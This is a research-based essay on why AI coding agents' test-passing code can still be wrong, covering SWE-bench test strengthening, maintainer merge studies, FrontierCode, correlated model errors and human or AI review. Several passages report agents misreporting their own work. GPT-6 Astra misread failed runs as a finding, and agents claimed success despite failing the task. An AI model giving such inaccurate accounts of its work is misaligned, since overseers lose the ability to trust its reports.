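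To find such holes, Yu and colleagues first had a language model write extra tests for the code that each official fix affects. The model then wrote faulty variants of the fix, and for each variant that passed the existing tests, it added a test to reject it. In the clinics' case, a faulty variant of the refund code might always pay 80 euros. It would pass the tests at 72, 60 and 50 hours, revealing the hole, so the model would add a test at 30 hours.

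The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The patches came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's public ranking at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counted the released verdicts for all 39 agents and found a rejection rate of 18.6% (2,682 of 14,446 patches).

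Extra tests from the first prompt alone exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Aiming further tests at lines that had not yet run raised the number only to 198, while adding the faulty variants raised it to 251. Most of the rejected patches had substantive faults. The researchers examined 100 of them by hand and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

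A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

The method needs a correct solution from which to derive the faulty variants and the new tests, but a business that commissions new software doesn't have one.

### When the test is at fault

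Stronger tests can also reject good code. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 strengthened suites by hand and found 53 that required code to share some peculiarity of the official fix. They corrected these before calculating the results above. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total.

Shen and colleagues suspect that many over-strict tests remain. They examined 60 Django patches that had failed the stronger tests and judged eight of them correct. Seven of the eight had failed over details that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the other had failed because the test was broken. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the issue required the behaviour on which each of the other 52 had failed, and answered yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. Nobody checked Claude's judgements by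 hand, and the sample covers a single project. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose AI code-review software looks better if strict tests are to blame for its misses.

The password example shows why such judgements are difficult. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, so a patch that fails on them can be faithful to the request and still break a user's system. The stronger test seems unfair because it goes beyond the written request, but it may be right given what users need.

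OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The first process classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The audit found four main flaws, some of which raise scores and others lower them.

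| Flaw | Effect on the score | What it would look like at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Rejects correct code | The test accepts only a function named `cancel_visit` |
| Underspecified request | Rejects code that does all it was asked to do | A hidden test expects 40 euros at 30 hours, but nobody mentioned notice periods |
| Low-coverage test | Accepts incomplete code | Every test gives more than 48 hours' notice |
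| Misleading request | Rejects code that follows the request | The request promises a full refund and the test expects half |

A model may therefore fail or pass a task on this benchmark because the test is flawed. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. To pass others, a model would have had to guess an unstated requirement or remember the original fix from its training. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

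OpenAI is right to treat underspecified requests as a flaw in a benchmark, since it is unfair to penalize an agent for missing a rule it had no way of finding. Removing such tasks makes a benchmark fairer, but the clinics' request is underspecified in the same way, so removing them also makes the benchmark less like the work clients give agents.

### What maintainers would merge

Another way to judge code that passes its tests is to show it to a project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes the project accepts. In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know who or what had written the code, and they decided whether they would merge each pull request into the project.

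The maintainers also reviewed 47 pull requests by human developers, all of which the projects had really merged in the past. They approved only 68% of them. Reviewers differ, and standards change, so even good work doesn't score 100% in such a test. METR therefore expressed each model's merge rate as a share of this human baseline. If maintainers would merge an agent's work on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate is:

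34 / 68 = 50%

Averaged over five models, the merge rate was 34.9 points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The underlying averages follow from these two gaps. If m is the unadjusted merge rate, then:

- m / 0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7, so m is about 23%
- test pass rate: 23 + 35 = about 58%
- adjusted merge rate: 23 / 0.68 = about 33%

Out of 100 tasks, agents wrote code that passed the tests for about 58, and after the adjustment, maintainers would have merged about 33. Maintainers would have rejected a little over 40% of the passing work, which METR describes as roughly half.

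The baseline is the least certain number in this calculation because it comes from only 47 human pull requests. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR did not include in its own error estimate. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved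 on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much lower than that of the Anthropic models.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the first review. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

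### FrontierCode: grading by maintainers' rules

Maintainers can't review every run of every new model, so Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to turn their judgement into rules that a machine can apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which was published in June and has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

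Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change that failed one. They can cover slow code and edits outside the task as well as wrong behaviour. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it receives a weighted score that also counts lesser matters such as readability.

Several criteria cover what ordinary tests miss. One limits which files an agent may change and by how much. Another checks the agent's own tests by running them on the code from before the change, where they should fail. The clinics' first test would meet this standard because the old system has no way to cancel a visit, but it would still leave late cancellations untested.

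In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that the program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's criteria require the first form below, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
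```

Both versions print the same text to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes there. No test of the printed output could distinguish them. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send the first line to the file and the rest to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the code scored zero even though it behaved correctly at the time.

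At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Scores on the 100 hardest tasks rose quickly over the following months, and in October Cognition released a harder version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the following scores:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
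| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

These scores don't give the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. If half of an agent's solutions fail a blocker and the other half earn 90% of the available points, its score is 45%. The share that clears every blocker can't be lower than the score and is probably higher.

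The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated conditions that an agent could infer from the request and the existing code. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a similar place nearby. An agent that fixes only the first does what the request says but leaves the other bug in the product. These criteria come closer to the clinics' problem than anything in SWE-bench, but they still depend on the answer being somewhere in the code, and the 48-hour rule isn't there.

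Writing the criteria also exposed mistakes in human work, which shows that a merged fix can't be fully trusted as a standard of correctness either. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle cases that the merged code had missed. In one instance, an AI agent found a security hole in the original project's code.

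Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark. Showing where agents fall short can help sell a product that promises to do better, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to advertise SWE-2 as nearly equal to Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. But Cognition then published the new version of the benchmark, on which SWE-2 lost more than half of its score. Lu and colleagues said they had no plans to release the tasks, so that models couldn't train on them, but this also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. The version 1.1 scores on the website of the research organization Epoch AI aren't an independent check, because Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

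Epoch AI tested AI models on work that its staff regularly do, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The experiment ran to completion, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted these failures and reported them as a finding about the models.

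*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on such tasks, and none met the standard for employees. Much of this work isn't programming, so the results are weak evidence about merge rates. But they suggest that the latest models have not closed the gap between high benchmark scores and acceptable work.

### Requirements or style?

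It matters a great deal to a business whether maintainers reject code because it does the wrong thing or because they dislike how it reads. The studies give only a rough split between these two reasons.

METR's categories separate style from behaviour, but they don't isolate misunderstood requirements. A change may fail to solve the problem because of a misreading or an ordinary programming error. A more useful measure here is how often maintainers judged a pull request to be more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. By that looser standard, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore came from near misses, which were probably rejected over small complaints. The other two thirds needed more work, though some of that work could still have been on style.

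The stronger tests of Yu and colleagues ignore style, so every patch they reject behaves differently from the official fix. They rejected almost a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests. But in a sample of 60 rejected patches that Shen and colleagues examined, only 6 clearly failed to do something the issue required and another 14 were unclear, which puts the share between 10% and 33%. If the sample were typical, about 19 of every 100 patches that pass the original tests would fail the stronger ones, and between 2 and 6 of those 19 would violate the written request. The rest would differ from the official fix in ways that may or may not matter to users.

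Across these results, a modest share of test-passing AI code clearly fails the request, a larger share fails in situations the request didn't mention, and much of the rest works but is poorly written or fits badly into the project. This doesn't justify claiming that half of all such code does the wrong thing, or dismissing the rejections as a matter of taste.

Bad style can become a failed requirement later, as the logging example suggests. Suppose the agent writes the price of a visit, 80 euros, separately into the refund code, the receipt and the monthly report instead of storing it in one place. Every test passes. A year later the clinics raise the price to 90 euros, and a developer updates the receipt and the report but overlooks the refund code. A patient who cancels a week ahead then gets 80 euros back after paying 90.

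## How one misreading spreads to the tests and the automated review

A coding agent that misunderstands the refund rule usually gets more than the code wrong, because it often also writes the plan, the tests and the description of the change. On some teams, a second model then reviews the result. If all of these repeat the misreading, each one seems to confirm the others.

### From the plan to the approval

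Suppose the agent takes "get their money back" to mean a full refund at any time. Its plan includes the step "refund the full price", and its code refunds 80 euros. The agent then notices that its tests cover only early cancellations, so it adds a late one:

```
def test_late_cancellation():
    visit = book_visit(hours_from_now=30)
    cancel(visit)
    assert visit.refunded == 80
```

The test passes. The agent opens a pull request with the description "Patients can cancel online and get a full refund. Tests cover early and late cancellations." An AI reviewer reads the description, the code and the tests, finds that they match, and approves the change.

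| Artefact | Content | What the agent or reviewer compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Refund the full price | The manager's request |
| Code | Refund 80 euros | The plan |
| Test | 80 euros at 30 hours' notice | The code |
| Description | "A full refund" | The code and the tests |
| Review | Approval | The description, the code and the tests |

Every comparison succeeds, but none of them is with what the clinics do, which is to refund 40 euros at 30 hours' notice. Only the plan was based on something the clinics wrote, and that request didn't contain the refund rule. The extra test makes the error harder to spot, because a reviewer who wonders about late cancellations will find a test for them and move on.

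Pandey describes a similar hypothetical scenario in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog. An agent misinterprets an ambiguous requirement early on and makes all its later decisions fit that interpretation, and the code passes the build, the tests and the review. Pandey gives no figures for how often this happens.

### The chance that a misreading escapes

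A misreading reaches users if it occurs and every check misses it. With three checks, the probability is:

P(escape) = P(M) × P(miss₁ | M) × P(miss₂ | M, miss₁) × P(miss₃ | M, miss₁, miss₂)

M stands for the misreading, and the vertical bar means "given that". The last factor is the chance that the third check misses a misreading that the first two missed. This chance can be much higher than that check's miss rate for errors in general.

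The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent misreads 20% of requests, and the three checks are the agent's second look at its plan, the tests it generates, and an AI review. If the checks fail independently, with miss rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, then 2% of requests end in an undetected misreading. If the checks share the misreading, the miss rates might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and about 10% do:

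- independent checks: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02
- checks that share the misreading: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1008

| Out of 1,000 requests | Independent checks | Checks that share the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Misread by the agent | 200 | 200 |
| Left after the second look at the plan | 80 | 180 |
| Left after the generated tests | 40 | 144 |
| Left after the AI review | 20 | 101 |

A team could arrive at the 2% by measuring how well each check catches ordinary bugs and multiplying the results. It would then underestimate the risk fivefold.

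If two checks each miss half of all errors and fail independently, a quarter of the errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, half get past both, and the second check adds nothing. If the agent asked better questions and misread 10% of requests instead of 20%, half as many misreadings would get past both checks, however much the errors they miss overlap.

### Programs written separately that fail together

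Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. The calculation behind this method, called N-version programming, assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently of each other, at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so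 on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can do by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed a lack of understanding of geometry, not the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment and corrected. They warned that their result came from one small program and didn't show that N-version programming never works.

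In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to agents from several companies and got 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages. Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguity about angles in the specification, although Knight and Leveson had thought it contained no ambiguities that could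 explain the shared faults in their experiment.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that voting removed the faults found in only one program but had almost no effect on the shared one.

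### Errors that language models share

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a wider range of tasks. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, they had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. The programs were most likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest permitted input. The clinics' limits of 48 and 24 hours are inputs of that kind.

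Models also share errors about rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

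It's unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both studies support the idea that models share misreadings, but neither had one model review another's work, so they don't measure how often a reviewer repeats a misreading.

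### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

The late-cancellation test is wrong because the agent took the expected refund from the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, then ran every test on both the faulty and the corrected version of the method. One method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text have the same content. The faulty version returned "no" if the program stored the two texts in different formats, and a model wrote a test that required this wrong result.

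| Tests that | Written from faulty code (%) | Written from corrected code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Require the bug (pass only on the faulty version) | 3.84 | 0.46 |
| Expose the bug (fail only on the faulty version) | 2.98 | 8.51 |

The percentages are small because most tests don't touch the bug. But when the models saw faulty code, they wrote more tests that required the buggy behavior than tests that exposed it. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from corrected code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that faulty code may more easily mislead models that understand code better.

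Common test-generation tools make the problem worse by discarding or repairing any test that fails on the current code. A test must fail on faulty code to reveal the fault, so these tools remove the tests that would help. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied the consequences by planting small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects. They used only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and kept the failing tests that a normal tool would discard. Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the generated tests required the faulty behaviour, and 2.4 to 4.8% revealed it.

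After several later changes to the project, 83 to 91% of the tests that needed a fault in order to pass still needed it. When the researchers put the faults from many changes into one codebase, the projects' own tests detected only 14 to 30% of them. The faults were artificial, and real misreadings may be easier or harder to notice. At the clinics, though, a test that expects a refund of 80 euros at 30 hours could easily stay in the suite for years, because it fails only when somebody corrects the refund.

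An agent's own passing tests are therefore weak evidence that it understood the task. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In some stages, the agent's own tests passed at the end of some attempts and failed at the end of others. Across these stages, attempts that ended with the agent's tests passing also passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for attempts that ended with them failing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which an agent failed to do what was asked. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success.

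Writing the tests first doesn't solve this if the same agent writes the tests and the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the tests, then the code, and improves both in rounds. Most of the system's failures were programs that passed the agent's tests but failed the project's, which the paper calls "internally consistent but incomplete".

### Reviewers who see only the code

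Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that an AI reviewer without a specification can check the code only against itself. He tested this in three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug apiece. A reviewer saw each function five times, with only a neutral description of it.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule and a page count that was off by one. Claude found every bug in every run. The second used mistakes that break a convention of a particular trade. Claude always found three of these, including an insurance calculation that assumed 365 days in every year. It found an error in valuing a start-up in four of five runs.

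It never found the fifth, a function that estimates an interest rate between two known ones. The code used linear interpolation, but the bond market's convention is log-linear. Halfway between 2% and 4%, linear interpolation gives 3%, while log-linear interpolation of the two rates gives about 2.83%. The code was tidy and its arithmetic was correct. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted but declared the function correct.

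The third experiment compared four reviewers on five more conventions. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found the bug.

| Subject of the bug | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis coding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
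| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four missed the diagnosis coding rule that the code for an external cause, such as a fall, can't be a patient's principal diagnosis. The fuel function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude labeled the swapped values as the official ones in every run.

These experiments show that such blind spots exist, but they don't measure how common they are. Zietsman chose the bugs to test his own hypothesis, and each reviewer had only five runs per function. Two of the four reviewers ran on Claude models, so the panel was less varied than it looks. Zietsman also wrote machine-checkable scenarios that caught all 15 bugs, but he already knew where the bugs were. Small details could change the results. For example, Amazon Q found the gas-day bug every time until he removed an unused line that hinted at it.

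All the conventions in these experiments have been published, so a model could have learned them in training. But the clinics' refund rule is unwritten, so a reviewer could at most raise the possibility that such a rule exists.

### Reviewers who also see the request

An AI reviewer often gets the original request along with the code. Shen and colleagues tested this arrangement in November 2026. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 AI-written patches for the web framework Django at three levels of effort, for a total of 810 reviews. Each reviewer received the issue and the code and could run its own tests. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct when measured mainly against the stronger SWE-ABS tests.

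| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort (%) | Correct patches rejected (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67 / 47 / 45 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65 / 60 / 49 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78 / 64 / 51 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

At every setting, the automated reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped, though Opus barely improved above medium. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches with no recorded reasoning, and 6 of them were wrong.

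However, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may have checked for more than the issue specified. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted 17 of those 32, but only one of the six patches that seemed clearly to violate the request. Six patches are far too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is what one would expect if reviewers mostly catch errors they can identify from the written request.

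In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made it wrong. A reviewer at the clinics might write "late cancellations also receive a full refund" and approve the change because nothing in the request rules out those refunds. That remark could be more useful than the approval if it reaches somebody who knows the refund rule.

Memorizing an official fix may also make an automated reviewer more likely to accept a wrong patch. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from the issue text alone, which suggests it had seen them in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues where it could reproduce the whole fix, and 31% where it could reproduce only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the memorized fix instead of with the issue, though the issues whose fixes it memorized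 may simply be harder.

Two of the researchers have an interest in the review tool Trust My Bot, but the researchers concluded that no setting is a strong safeguard, which is unfavorable to the tool. The study covers only one family of models.

The description that comes with a change could also influence a reviewer. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code and varied only the surrounding prompt. The verdicts shifted when the prompt included cues such as an appeal to authority or a claim that one version was refined. Irrelevant text reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77% to 63%. The effect may differ for pull requests, where a reviewer judges one change instead of choosing between two. The agent's confident sentence about "a full refund" is still unlikely to make the reviewer more suspicious.

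### When another check helps

AI review and AI-written tests are still useful for catching ordinary bugs, which are a large part of what goes wrong in software. Claude caught every textbook bug in Zietsman's first experiment. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), generated tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs when the model received relevant context, while human-written tests caught 5. The human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison wasn't equal, but it shows that generated tests can find faults that a project's existing tests miss.

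Shen and colleagues' results also look better from a team's point of view. Suppose one in six incoming changes is wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for Django. Out of 600 changes, Opus at medium effort would stop about 53 of the 100 wrong ones and reject about 29 of the 500 correct ones. About 91% of the changes it accepts would be correct, up from 83% before review, at an average cost of about 9 cents per review.

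A reviewer from a different model family can reduce shared errors. Gemini caught the fuel mistake that Claude and Codex missed, and in the experiments of Nogueira and colleagues, mixed groups achieved more of the possible gain from voting than groups from one model. Mixing families helps only if at least one of the models can supply the rule, and none of the four reviewers could supply the one about diagnosis codes.

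An outside reference can help where a different model can't. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that rewrote existing utilities, such as `make`, which builds programs from their source files. The new `make` passed all the agents' own tests, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Using it to build real software exposed several missing features, which took about another week to add. When the documentation was unclear, the human operator could run the original utility to check the correct behaviour.

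Even a description of what the code should do can serve as a partial reference. When Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had a model describe a method's purpose and then write tests from that description alone, the share of tests that exposed the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the share that required the bug in order to pass fell from 3.84% to 2.69%. Giving the model both the description and the faulty code barely helped. The model had derived the description from the same faulty code, so it could recover only what names and context suggested, and a function named `cancel` gives no hint of a 48-hour limit.

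The outside reference for the refund rule has to come from the clinics. In the invented example, 101 of 1,000 requests still contained an undetected misreading after three checks that shared it. A second AI reviewer that missed 70% of these would leave about 71. If the manager instead looked at what a patient gets back when cancelling with 30 hours' notice, and caught four out of five such errors, about 20 would remain. Once she has set the refund at 40 euros, an executable specification can check every later version of the code against her answer. But she first has to see an example of a late cancellation, and an agent that treats every refund as full is unlikely to show her one.

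## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A human reviewer could stop the 80-euro refund if she knew about the 48-hour rule, but it isn't in the pull request. She sees the changed lines, the agent's description, and a report that the tests passed. To judge whether the change does what the clinics need, she would also have to know why they wanted online cancellation, how they handle refunds, and what is missing from the code.

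Reviewers lacked this context long before coding agents existed. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) say reviewers' main challenge is understanding why a change was made and how it should behave. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports the same complaint from developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar, who also had to switch between tasks too often.

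A reviewer can at least ask a colleague who wrote a change what the client wanted, but the person who submits an agent's change may know only the original request. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how communication changes with AI-written pull requests, 74 described missing intent or context that they had to reconstruct. One wrote that "AI does not have tacit knowledge, a human does."

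### Why a missing rule is hard to see

Suppose the agent had guessed that refunds depend on notice, but had chosen the wrong limit. The pull request would mark the added lines with plus signs:

```
+ def cancel(appointment):
+     appointment.status = "cancelled"
+     if hours_until(appointment.start) >= 36:
+         refund(appointment.payment, 80)
```

A reviewer who had never heard of the clinics' policy might still ask where the 36 came from. The agent's actual version always refunds 80 euros, so it gives her no such clue.

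She can object to this version only if she thinks of a condition that it lacks. She could imagine many, such as a rule about notice, visits that an insurer paid for, or patients who cancel every month. Most of these rules don't exist at these clinics, and colleagues would soon tire of a reviewer who asked about them all.

Her chance of catching the missing rule is roughly:

P(catch) = P(knows the rule) × P(thinks of it | knows it) × P(objects | thinks of it)

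Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the developers who might review the change know the rule, 60% of those think of it while reading, and 90% of those who think of it object.

- as things stand: 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 5.4%
- if they all read with perfect attention and always object: 0.10 × 1 × 1 = 10%
- if they all know the rule but read as before: 1 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%

The formula doesn't count cases where someone who doesn't know the rule happens to ask the right question. Even so, asking reviewers to be more careful can't help much when few of them know what to look for.

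### Plausible code and automation bias

Anyone who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis points out that reviewers face no such test and can approve a change they wrongly believe they understand. He connects this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to think we understand a mechanism better than we do. Psychologists first showed it by asking students to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. A reviewer may likewise follow all three lines of the refund code and feel that she understands the feature, yet be unable to say why a late cancellation should earn as large a refund as an early one.

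Spinellis also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions and to overlook problems the system failed to address. He gives a missing test as an example of an overlooked problem, and a missing refund rule is the same kind of problem.

Reading the code before thinking about what the software needs to do probably makes this worse. A developer who hasn't seen the code might say that the refund for cancelling the evening before depends on the clinics' policy. After reading it, she is more likely to check whether the code pays out 80 euros. Psychologists call this pull towards a first answer anchoring.

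The experimental evidence for anchoring in code review is indirect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Developers who were given a review concentrated on the places it pointed to instead of searching elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) appears to summarize the same experiment. It reports that the AI reviews increased the number of minor problems people found but not the number of serious ones, and didn't save time or raise their confidence. This shows that an AI-written review can steer a person's attention, but not how often AI-written code leads a reviewer to adopt a wrong interpretation of the requirement.

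### What labels do to a reviewer

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are more suspicious of code when they think an AI wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label naming an AI tool and the prompt it had supposedly received. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

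Participants spent more time looking at labelled passages, up to 60% more when the code was complex, but their eyes jumped about the same distance from one point to the next. Shorter jumps would have suggested more detailed reading, so the researchers concluded that the label made people spend longer on the code without making them more thorough.

Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt in their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This could expose an agent that ignored its instructions, but the code at the clinics gives patients their money back, as the prompt instructed. Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. That habit would be unhelpful at the clinics, where the agent's late-cancellation test checks for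 the wrong refund.

A larger experiment found no effect from an AI label but a clear one from the author's job title. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. They randomly described each piece's author as a junior or principal engineer, and as having used AI or not. Engineers rated the same code higher for quality, readability and security when they thought a principal engineer had written it. On standardized scales, the differences were modest, at 0.15 points for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence.

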